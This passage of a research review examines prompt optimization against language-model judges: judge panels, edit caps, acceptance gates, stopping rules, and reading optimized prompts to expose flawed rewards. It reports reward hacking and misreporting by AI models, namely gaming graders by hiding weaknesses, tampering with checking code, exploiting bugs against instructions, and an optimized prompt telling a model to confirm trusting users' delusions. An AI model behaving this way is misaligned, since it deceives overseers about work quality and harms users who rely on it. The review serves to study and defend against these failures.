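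Tuning a judge can also overfit it to a few examples. One prompt reached 80% agreement on the 15 repositories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on all 54. If the 54 include those 15, it agreed on 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The drop may reflect overfitting, but part of it may also come from the labels. Engineers rated only 15 of the 54 and a model rated the rest, and the engineers' ratings may have been easier to match.

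Human ratings can also go into the judge's prompt as worked examples. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a judge that was given examples drawn from 20 human-rated samples. Its agreement with people on ten other samples rose from 0.80 to 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ten samples are too few to show how reliable that gain is.

### Optimizing one judge for several criteria

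A company that wants its judge to assess correctness, completeness and safety could use a prompt optimizer to bring the judge's ratings closer to human ratings. Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, found two ways this can fail. Their judge, the small model Qwen3-8B, rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. They measured success by the rank correlation between the judge's ratings and experts' ratings, averaged over the four criteria.

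The optimizer was a version of TextGrad. After the judge rated a batch of summaries, one model criticized the ratings, another turned the criticisms into suggested edits, and a third rewrote the instructions. Darshan and Divekar varied which of these steps handled one criterion at a time and which handled all four together.

In the first kind of failure, the suggestions become vague. Another language model rated how closely each set of suggestions addressed a single criterion, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 9.0 when the model writing the suggestions dealt with one criterion per call and 3.7 when it dealt with all four in one call. The rewriting step followed both kinds of suggestions faithfully, so vague suggestions led to vague instructions. In six of ten settings, no later prompt beat the original instruction, which was to rate from 1 to 5.

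The other failure occurs even when the instructions are specific. Four separate judges, each with a prompt optimized for one criterion, averaged a correlation of 0.305. When Darshan and Divekar put the best instruction for each criterion into one prompt, the correlation fell to 0.220, below the 0.284 of the original combined prompt. They suggest that long instructions drew attention away from short ones, since the one for fluency had grown to about 800 tokens while the one for relevance still had about four. But length alone doesn't explain the result, because the correlation for relevance rose from 0.208 with the original prompt to 0.257 with the new one, and the largest loss was in consistency.

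These failures may also depend on the model. With DeepSeek's v4 models, every way of optimizing the four criteria together improved the judge, to between 0.409 and 0.429. Separate prompts started lower but gained more, rising from 0.287 to 0.403. All these figures are averages of three runs and use whichever of the 12 steps scored best on the test data, so they probably overstate the gains.

A team can avoid interference between instructions by calling the judge once per criterion, at several times the cost. Darshan and Divekar measured the judge's agreement with experts on existing summaries, but they did not test whether a judge with a better prompt is harder to game.

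### Combining the scores of several judges

If judges make different mistakes, a prompt that exploits one of them should gain less from a panel. The simplest panel averages the scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two more cautious rules, which Coste and colleagues developed for reward models. One uses the lowest score, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

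penalized score = mean − λ · variance

The weight λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three judges score the replies from two of the dishwasher company's candidate prompts.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean | Lowest | Penalized, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Prompt B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The mean favors A, while the other two rules favor B. If A gets its high scores from section numbers that only judges 1 and 2 reward, B may well be the better choice. But judge 3 may be wrong, perhaps because it misreads the manual, in which case the cautious rules reject the better prompt. The result also depends on λ, since A wins again when λ = 0.5.

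None of these rules helps against a bias that all the judges share. Suppose an optimizer adds "Use bullet points" to prompt B, which makes the replies 0.02 worse, and every judge adds 0.05 for bullets. Each score rises by 0.03, and so do the mean and the lowest score. The variance doesn't change, so the worse prompt ranks higher under all three rules.

For random errors, the benefit of a panel depends on how strongly the judges' errors correlate. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

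σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

A panel of J judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine judges from seven model families. Each judge labeled 1,000 sentence pairs by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair also had labels from 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

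All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points, though a team would need correct answers to know which judge was best. Some of the shared errors may reflect disputed labels, because Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed. But on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

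Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families, and the correlation was highest between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%, so a change that helps one judge doesn't necessarily help a panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that ten judges provided as much information as about 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

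Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the panel's own scores, including how much the judges disagree, can reveal these shared errors. If every judge gives 0.05 more to replies with bullets, the bullets may make the replies 0.05 better, or every judge may overrate those replies by 0.05. The scores would be identical in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as the technicians' verdicts, can distinguish them.

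Afrin and Shihab also derive a limit on how much a panel overrates the winner when software picks the highest-scoring of K candidates. If v is the variance of the panel's error and extreme errors are no more common than in a bell curve, the winner's score exceeds its quality by at most √(2v · ln K) on average, plus any constant bias. With no constant bias, the limit for one judge with v = 1 and 50 candidates is 2.80. Using nine judges with Kohli's correlation lowers it to 1.89, but expanding the search to about 5,000 candidates raises it back to 2.80.

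They then compared ways of combining scores on 120 school arithmetic problems. A very small language model had written 32 answers to each, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer. Ranking answers by the mean score from five evaluators put a correct answer first for 12 problems. Ranking by the lowest of the five scores or by the penalized mean did so for 13 problems each, and ranking by the best single evaluator's score did so for 9. None of these differences is statistically clear. Averaged over all choices of evaluator, using five instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points and more clearly reduced how much the scores were overstated.

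The answers in that test were fixed in advance, so the model writing them could not adapt to the panel. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) did train language models against panels of reward models. The panels reduced gaming compared with single reward models but did not eliminate it, because their members made similar errors. The closest test for prompt optimization is by Elganayni and colleagues, who ran a single search against the lowest score from a group of judges and got a mixed result. Wahi treats whether panels help inside a prompt search as an open question.

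### Caps on edits and examples

The other group of repairs restricts the search and leaves the judge unchanged. *SkillOpt* (2026), an optimizer for the written instructions that agents follow, ranks the proposed edits by expected usefulness at each step and applies only the top few. By default, it allows fewer edits per step as the search proceeds. It caps the edits because an unlimited rewrite can erase useful rules, add incompatible ones or fit the prompt to a single failure.

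Wahi's system rejects any proposal with more than two instruction edits or more than one new worked example. The limit rises to five edits if the model that diagnoses failures recommends restructuring. Examples get a stricter limit because an optimizer can copy a test case into the prompt. A new example must replace names and dates with placeholders, describe a general pattern instead of quoting a case, and state the principle behind it. The reviewing model also rejects text that copies about ten or more consecutive words from a training case. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* describes a similar check. Both checks catch word-for-word copying but rely on instructions to prevent paraphrase.

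Deciding which specific rules are legitimate is harder. A maximum contract length taken from company policy would still be right if someone replaced every test case, but the same number inferred from three cases that happened to fail might not be. The two rules could have identical wording, so no fixed check can distinguish them, and Wahi leaves the decision to the reviewing model.

A cap on edits per round limits how much the prompt's text changes, but not how much the outputs change. Adding "Always cite the section of the manual" is a single edit that changes every reply. The vocabulary preamble from Wahi's contract tests could also fit within a cap of two edits. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi adds that one edit can replace a large block of text, and that many small edits can accumulate. Two edits per round for 50 rounds can rewrite most prompts completely. Wahi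 therefore recommends recording the total change as well as the change per round, and measuring how much the outputs have changed on a separate set of inputs.

PrefPO's minimal variant uses a softer version of the same idea, telling the optimizer to change as little as possible. This slightly reduced the number of flagged prompts, but it also reduced the number of tasks that passed every run.

### When to stop

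In the length example, a search that stops when the judge's score levels off would lose the whole gain. Wahi's loop uses a similar rule, ending when the training pass rate hasn't improved for three rounds. This saves money when a search stalls, but it can't prevent overoptimization. For that, the team needs a measure that the optimizer isn't maximizing.

The measure only has to show when quality starts to fall, so its scores can be too high if the error is about the same in every round. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025) tested this on advice for rice growers that a model repeatedly revised. Language-model judges scored the advice 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than experts did, but the best judge's scores peaked within one round of the experts' scores in 87.5% of the series. The average of all the judges' scores did so in every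 series. The worst judge, which was the model that had written the advice, did so in 12.5%.

This was a single case study, and the paper doesn't present the procedure as a validated rule. Any one of those judges would be more likely to miss the peak if the optimizer were also maximizing its score.

People can supply the measure instead, but they have to mark many replies. Suppose the change in a technician's mark from one prompt to the next has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of 0.1, the company needs marks on about 70 replies per round, or 700 for a ten-round search. It can reduce this work by checking only every third round and keeping the earlier prompts, so that it can return to the best one. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) uses repeated comparisons on the same validation cases to decide when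 to stop and which earlier version to return. If the company uses the technicians' marks to choose a prompt, it needs other evidence to report how good that prompt is.

### Acceptance gates and 13 rejections

An acceptance gate decides whether a proposed edit enters the prompt. In Wahi's system, the software applies a patch p to the prompt S only if

M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

and keeps it only if

R(S with p) ≥ R(S)

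M is 1 if the patch passes every fixed check, T is 1 if the reviewing model approves it, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. The fixed checks enforce the two caps, look for phrases that tell the pipeline to open files or run commands, and confirm that the software can still read the prompt and that the required output format is unchanged. The reviewing model can't overrule a failed check, and it can't guarantee quality because it reads the patch and not the outputs.

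Over about 50 iterations on ten test suites, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the pipeline to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The pipeline passed an impossible canary case | 1 |

All six edits that lowered the pass rate had passed both the fixed checks and the model's review. One of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, so measuring the result prevented some damage.

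But the count of 13 doesn't measure the gates' effectiveness. Nobody counted the harmful edits the gates let through or the good ones they rejected, and the report doesn't compare the loop with one without them. Most optimizers already discard edits that lower the score, so the six reversals are little evidence of how well the new checks work. Some of the smaller drops may also have been noise. Both rejections for too many examples appear to come from conflicting instructions, since the optimizer's guidelines allowed three examples and the gate allowed one.

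The rule also does not fully prevent judge gaming. In the suites that Wahi scored with a judge, R is partly or wholly that judge's verdict, so an edit that games the judge raises R. The vocabulary preamble broke no formal rule and raised the pass rate, and only the reviewing model could have stopped it. Deleting the tax rules would also have raised R, because R relied on the false label.

A stricter gate can at least protect one group of cases from an edit aimed at another. *OpenJarvis* (2026), a system for personal assistants, sorts failures into clusters and accepts an edit only if the score rises on the targeted cluster and falls by no more than 1% on any other. The dishwasher company could use this to stop an edit about error codes from making answers about installation worse. With 20 questions per cluster, however, one lost question is a 5-point drop, so losing even one in another cluster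 would block the edit. If five other clusters each had an independent 20% chance of losing a question through noise, the gate would reject a harmless edit 67% of the time.

Gates also become less reliable when they reuse cases that the optimizer has learned from. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, the validation cases also supplied feedback to the optimizer. One prompt for classifying hearsay gained 12 points on those cases but lost 2 on the test set, and one for competition mathematics gained 6.2 points but lost 3.3.

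The extra checks use few tokens. In Wahi's run on 100 contract cases, diagnosing failures, writing the edit and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens, while running the test suite took about 45 million. The gates rejected nothing in that run.

### What each repair assumes

| Repair | Assumption | Cost | Test against an optimizer that can adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale before score | The judge's reasoning improves its verdict | Almost none if it already writes a rationale | None in Wahi's report |
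| Separate judge prompts for each criterion | Human ratings exist for every criterion | One call per criterion | None by Darshan and Divekar |
| Panel or disagreement penalty | The judges make different mistakes | One call per judge | Helped in training against reward models; mixed result in one prompt search |
| Caps and minimal changes | Harmful changes need a lot of new text | Slower search and some lost improvements | PrefPO's variant had slightly fewer flagged prompts; Wahi had no uncapped run for comparison |
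| Stopping on an independent measure | The measure detects a decline and stays independent | Human marks or hidden tests during the search | None in the rice study |
| Fixed checks | Someone foresaw the failure | Little computing, but regular upkeep | Wahi's optimizer could revise rejected edits, but nobody counted harmful ones that passed |

The last row understates how easily an optimizer can adapt, because Wahi's software returns the reason whenever a fixed check rejects an edit. The scan for forbidden phrases matches a fixed list, so a reworded edit with the same effect would pass.

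### Better judges or checks outside them

Wahi argues in the field report that teams should rely on checks outside the judge, treating its verdicts as advice and basing decisions on fixed rules and measured results. An optimizer searches for whatever errors remain in the judge, so even a more accurate judge can still steer it the wrong way. The failed rubric changes are Wahi's main evidence that a judge is hard to repair, though they came from one model family and only 54 repositories.

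A proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, cited by Kohli, is another reason not to expect too much from better judges. It shows that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of correct labels a team needs by more than half. This limit matters most to teams that evaluate the strongest models. It matters less to the dishwasher company, which can use a judge much stronger than the model that answers its customers.

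One reason to improve the judge is that fixed checks can't assess everything. Code can confirm that a reply has the right format, but not that it explains a repair clearly. Three kinds of failure on Wahi's own list have no mechanical remedy. One is the judge's reliance on standard phrases, which encouraged the vocabulary preamble. A judge that recognized equivalent reasons would have removed the incentive to add the preamble, but none of the fixed checks would have.

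Changing the judge can also make a large difference, as it did when Gozel replaced Opus with Haiku on the interval task. But commit-first judging, which helped on that task, did harm on another, and length-controlled scoring corrects only for length. A repair to the judge addresses the errors it targets, and a team may not know which errors its optimizer will exploit next.

Wahi has also proposed a better judge, which would divide the work among four roles: one lists the facts, one argues for a high score, one argues for a low score and one decides. Proven defects would put fixed limits on the score. A confirmed critical memory leak, for example, would limit the robustness score to 2 or less, however good the opposing arguments. Wahi hasn't tested this design, which needs four calls instead of one, and warns that debate can make a judge more confident without making it more accurate.

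In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi takes a milder position, calling the two kinds of repair complementary. The evidence fits this view better than a general preference for either. If code can state a requirement completely, a fixed check is cheaper than a judge and harder to game. For anything else, the team depends on a judge and on people who check it. Correcting the judge and testing the optimized prompt both require human marks, which are scarce. If the dishwasher company's technicians have time to mark 200 replies, the company can divide those marks between the two uses, but the test is no longer independent if it reuses marks that helped correct the judge.

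## What optimized prompts reveal about an exploitable reward

Reading an optimized prompt takes minutes, far less time than the technicians would need to mark 200 replies. If the dishwasher company's new prompt contains the line "Always cite the section of the manual", someone may ask why and discover that the judge gives credit for section numbers. A model trained on the same judge's scores could learn the same habit, but nobody could read it in the model's weights.

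*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) uses this difference to look for flaws in a reward, the usual name for the proxy score in training. Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. They also trained models on those rewards with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They then looked for the exploit in GEPA's prompts and in the trained models' reasoning.

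### The argument and its premises

The case for reading prompts rests on five premises:

1. The search changes only the prompt, so any new behavior comes from a change in its text.
2. A language model writes that text in ordinary English.
3. If an exploit raises the reward, the search will find it.
4. Someone who reads the prompt will recognize the exploit.
5. Deleting the lines that describe the exploit will stop it and leave the useful instructions working.

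The first premise is true by construction, but the change to the text can be a deletion. In Wahi's tax case, the optimizer raised the score by deleting correct rules. The final prompt contained nothing about tax, so a reader would have needed the earlier version to notice the deletion.

The second premise held in these experiments, where GEPA never produced a completely unreadable prompt. It fails for some other methods, such as GCG, which follows numerical gradients and can produce random-looking strings that still control a model's behavior. Biddulph and Carroll don't expect an optimizer like GEPA to produce unreadable prompts unless someone trains the optimizer model to write them. The last three premises need evidence.

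The usual way to look for an exploit in a trained model is to read its reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. Biddulph and Carroll list several weaknesses of this approach. Some models answer without writing any reasoning, and others may drift into text that nobody can follow. A model also needn't write down a decision it can make in a single step, such as agreeing with a user, whereas cheating on a programming task usually takes planning that shows up in the reasoning. Reasoning is available only for tasks someone has run, so it can't show what the model would do with a rare input. Even when a reader finds an exploit, they can't remove it by deleting a line, as they could with a prompt.

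### Three flawed rewards

Hinted MMLU uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general and specialist knowledge. Half the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a fake script that appears to grade the response. The model is rewarded for following the hint on these questions and for answering correctly on the rest. Suppose a model gets 80% of the questions right without using the hints and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. If it ignores the hints, it earns about 43% of the maximum reward, because it is rewarded on a hinted question only when it happens to choose the hinted answer. If it follows every hint, it earns 90%, but its accuracy falls from 80% to 40%.

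In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about incorrect or speculative ideas. Each user has memories of past conversations, which show whether they followed an AI system's advice uncritically or checked it. The reward favors agreeing with the trusting users. For skeptical users, it includes a criterion that the response suggest talking to a human. The setting imitates training on user feedback, which can teach a model to tell people what they want to hear.

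In Word Chain, the model links words so that each neighboring pair forms a familiar phrase. For example, ROCK, ROLL, DICE is valid because of "rock and roll" and "roll the dice". The model must also criticize its own chain. A language-model grader reads this criticism and may reject a link if the model admits a weakness, so the model gets a higher reward by claiming that every link is sound.

Only Word Chain involves judge gaming, because a grading error raises the reward there. In the other two settings, the experimenters wrote the wrong behavior into the reward, so even a flawless grader would have rewarded it.

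### What the prompts and the reasoning contained

Biddulph and Carroll compared prompts optimized with GEPA to trained models over a range of exploit rates (the share of responses that use the exploit). They checked whether each prompt described the exploit and whether the trained models' reasoning mentioned it. A clear majority of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation also described the exploit. In all three settings, trained models with similar exploit rates mentioned it less consistently.

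In Targeted Sycophancy, the trained models sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's idea, but they very rarely mentioned that their answer depended on how trusting the user was. One of GEPA's prompts set out the whole procedure, instructing the model to search the user's memories and classify the user as "The Skeptic", who consults professionals and checks facts, or "The Believer", who carries out advice without review. The model was to treat a Skeptic's suspicion as a delusion or a stress reaction, and a Believer's as objectively true. If the user thinks that tiles are tracking them, the prompt's sample replies refer a Skeptic to a mental health professional and recommend signal-blocking pouches to a Believer.

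The comparison favors prompts in two ways. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning about them, so the reasoning was likely to reveal little. On a programming task, it might do as well as the prompt. The two measures also count different things, because one prompt governs every response, while each piece of reasoning belongs to only one. Someone who only wants to know whether a reward has a flaw can read the reasoning from many responses. If the exploit appears in the reasoning for 10% of responses, there is a 99.5% chance that it appears in at least one of 50 independent samples. But this takes more reading than a single prompt, and it helps little with something that almost never appears in the reasoning, such as the user's trust.

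The comparison also starts from prompts that already produce the exploit, so it shows how often such prompts describe the exploit but not how often GEPA finds one.

### Deleting the exploit from the prompt

After GEPA finished, a language model deleted the parts of the prompts that described the exploit, a step Biddulph and Carroll call sanitization. Sanitization generally lowered the exploit rate and the proxy score, and raised the true reward, their measure of what the task was meant to achieve. The prompts had therefore also contained legitimate improvements, which survived the edit.

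In a few cases, the editing model deleted the main description of the exploit but left phrases that still induced it, though less often. One was "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made the model more likely to copy the answer from a fake grading script. In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model confirm users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of the exploit can also induce it without any explanation. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader could probably catch such leftovers. Technical terms are easier to miss than a mention of a grading script.

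They also developed a method that automatically cuts the parts of a prompt that don't contribute to the reward. Applied to the prompt about Skeptics and Believers, it removed the formatting rules and the line about jargon, and kept the two types of user and how to answer each. The line about jargon probably added nothing to the reward while the prompt openly told the model to confirm Believers' suspicions. If an editor deletes the instruction to confirm suspicions first, the jargon may be all that still pushes the model toward pseudoscience, which is a reason to shorten a prompt before deleting the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll show one prompt edited in this order, but they didn't combine the two steps in their experiments.

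The remaining part of that prompt told the model to reply that there is no scientific evidence, to cite causes such as stress and fatigue, and to recommend something like therapy. These instructions suit a setting where the users' ideas are wrong or speculative. But a user who rightly suspected a gas leak might get the same dismissal, and the true reward in this setting can't measure that harm.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) offers a parallel from training. Its models had to build an arithmetic expression from given numbers and could cheat by tampering with the code that checked it. During training, the experimenters added a sentence to the prompt meant to bring out the cheating, and two small Qwen models then cheated almost 100% of the time. When the experimenters removed the sentence for the test, the cheating almost disappeared. Deleting text can thus switch off an exploit even after training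 has changed the weights, at least if the text was present throughout training. However, the experimenters had written the sentence themselves, so they knew exactly what to delete.

### Recognizing an exploit in plain English

An instruction to confirm the delusions of trusting people is obviously wrong, but instructions that exploit a judge's errors often look like good advice. "Use bullet points" and "Always cite the section of the manual" could appear in any carefully written prompt, and readers can't tell from the wording that a judge overrates the result.

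Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, provide some evidence on how well a language model recognizes exploits written in plain English. They built 72 simulated systems of rules, such as an airline's ticket conditions, and trained a model to write strategies that earned a high score under them. Many strategies followed the rules while defeating their purpose. When the trained model reviewed its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. It reliably caught loopholes with explicit legal or ethical cues but often missed those that relied on ambiguous procedures or interactions between institutions. An independent reader might do better than a model reviewing its own work.

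Besides reading the prompt, the dishwasher company can test a suspicious line by deleting it and running the pipeline again. Deleting the line about section numbers would lower the judge's score but leave the technicians' verdicts unchanged, which would show that the line doesn't improve quality. This test requires technicians' verdicts, and it can miss an exploit that two lines share, because deleting either one leaves the other in place.

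If the company deletes the line and restarts the optimizer with the same judge, the judge will still reward the line, so the optimizer may add it back, perhaps in a less obvious form. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in training. Their software added a new rule against each loophole the model found, and they extended some runs from 10 rounds to 100. Later strategies often used the old mechanism, reworded so that it seemed to comply with the new rules.

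It is safer to use the prompt to find what to repair in the reward. Biddulph and Carroll suggest removing accidental hints from the questions in Hinted MMLU, and hiding the model's self-criticism from the grader in Word Chain. The dishwasher company could strip section numbers from the replies before the judge scores them. This would also protect any model later trained on the repaired reward.

### Showing the optimizer a trained model's responses

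In two of the three settings, none of GEPA's prompts earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Agrawal and colleagues, by contrast, found that GEPA beat GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, by 6% on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer runs. Biddulph and Carroll point out that GEPA makes a few large changes while training makes many small ones, and that some strategies may be hard to put into words.

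Using a trained model as a teacher partly closed the gap. GEPA's optimizer model saw examples of the teacher's responses on the same task and could write instructions for producing similar ones. This raised the reward that GEPA's prompts earned, even when the examples left out the teacher's reasoning. The method might therefore work with a teacher that writes no reasoning or whose reasoning is unreadable.

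This variant needs a trained teacher, so it can't warn a team about a reward before training begins, but it can help the team understand a model it already has. But if training raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.90 and the best prompt raises it only to 0.80, the prompt accounts for at most three quarters of the gain. The rest could come from ordinary skill or from an exploit that the prompt doesn't mention. Even an equal reward wouldn't prove that the prompt and the trained model earn it in the same way.

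### When the prompt mentions no exploit

A search can miss an exploit that training would find. Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three search methods that left the model's weights unchanged, giving each the same number of runs. Best-of-N sampled every strategy in one pass, iterative prompting showed the model the rules added so far, and EvoPrompt repeatedly combined and altered earlier strategies. They tested the methods on 72 rule systems. Thirty-two came from real regulations, with later amendments removed. The researchers planted loopholes in the other 40, half of which were set in realistic institutions and half in fictional worlds. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

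| Method | Real regulations | Planted, realistic | Planted, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Reinforcement learning did better on real regulations but had no advantage on planted loopholes. Biddulph and Carroll also planted their flaws, so their results may overstate how well a prompt search would find unintended ones. The comparison is indirect, because none of the three searches is GEPA and each looked for strategies for one rule system at a time.

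Planted flaws can also appear unusually often. When half the questions have hints, a batch of 20 almost always contains several. A flaw that affected one question in 1,000 would appear in about 2% of batches that size, and might never appear during optimization.

An optimized prompt may also omit an exploit that the model uses without being told to. In an early version of Word Chain, the model was supposed to assess its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but it often wrote no criticism at all, so GEPA could gain little by adding an instruction not to criticize. Biddulph and Carroll changed the task to require as many objections as possible to each phrase. They suggest that anyone testing a real reward may have to start with a model that doesn't already exploit it.

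If a model already uses an exploit in 95% of its responses, writing it into the prompt affects only the other 5%, and noise can easily hide such a small gain. The exploits that a model uses most are therefore the least likely to appear in its prompt.

Some models exploit flaws without encouragement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle and two other puzzles, in versions that contained a hidden solution and a bug. The models exploited such flaws in some games even when the prompt explicitly forbade it.

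For these cases, it may be better to measure the model and the judge directly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicted which of a judge's loopholes a model would exploit first during training. The prediction combined how often the untrained model produced each pattern with how often the judge accepted it. It ranked the right loophole first in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's error rate alone did so in 6. This method includes patterns that are already common in the model's output, which a prompt optimizer tends to leave out. But someone has to list the patterns in advance, whereas an optimized prompt can contain an exploit that nobody had thought of.

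Repeating the prompt search also makes an exploit less likely to stay hidden. If half of all runs produced a prompt that described the exploit, four independent runs would all miss it about 6% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if every run starts from a model that already uses the exploit.

### Whether a readable prompt is a predictable one

Wahi argues that a readable prompt doesn't make the model's behavior transparent, because the same instruction can interact differently with different inputs. The sentence about the grading script, for example, has a clear meaning, but few readers would predict from it that a model will copy wrong answers. Melcer and colleagues found the opposite mismatch when incorrect instructions made a model better at logic puzzles.

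*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analyzed about 20,000 records from real optimization runs, each of which paired a prompt and a question with whether the answer was correct. The study sorted prompt edits into families and found that the same family was associated with different changes in performance on different groups of tasks. These associations come from existing runs, so the edits may not have caused all the differences. They still suggest that an instruction that helps on one kind of question may not help on another.

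A readable prompt also doesn't explain why the optimizer wrote it. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) criticizes GEPA's search as a black box for this reason. Starting from a defective prompt for school arithmetic, GEPA lowered accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%. From the same prompt, the paper's optimizer, VISTA, reached 87.57%. VISTA states and labels a hypothesis about what is wrong before it rewrites the prompt, and tests several hypotheses side by side. It also restarts its search at random points, which may account for some of the improvement. Its labels give a reason for each edit, but that reason is a language model's guess about what caused a failure.

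## Comparing prompt optimization with training against learned evaluators

A team can discover a flaw in its judge by finding an exploit in an optimized prompt. How much the exploit also helps the team understand a model trained on that judge's scores depends on how similarly prompt optimization and training respond to the judge's errors. Researchers have studied training for longer, and since 2022 they have measured how quality changes as optimization against a learned evaluator increases.

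### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization with human raters would take an enormous number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. Any gap between the gold model's scores and the proxy's counted as the proxy's error.

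Gao and colleagues measured optimization pressure by the KL divergence between the optimized model's answers and the starting model's. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they fitted the gain in gold score with two formulas:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α determines the initial gain, and β determines the later loss. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

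| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

Best-of-N therefore loses its whole gain at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses its gain at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails for very small changes.

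Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. A KL penalty during training had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N did for a similar gain, partly because a model can change in ways that the scorer ignores. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimize. The two methods looked more alike when plotted by proxy score.

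### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons held up better, but they could not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their theory assumes that the true rewards of possible responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of these responses is relevant to any given question. If the preference data contain M comparisons and the model may move K nats from its starting distribution, the average gain is at most

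σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit reflects how strongly a model can favor good responses without moving more than K nats. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. Once K exceeds the second limit, moving further can't raise the guaranteed ceiling and may do harm if the proxy is imperfect. With p = 1, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the second limit on the gain by only 37%.

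To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gain from best-of-N rose roughly in line with √(log M), which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. But log M explained almost as much (99.0%), and fit slightly better when that proxy's labels were noisy. The square root was clearly the better fit only for the larger proxies. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses, so the formula remains untested for reinforcement learning. The formula is also hard to apply to an off-the-shelf judge, which doesn't come from a known number of comparisons.

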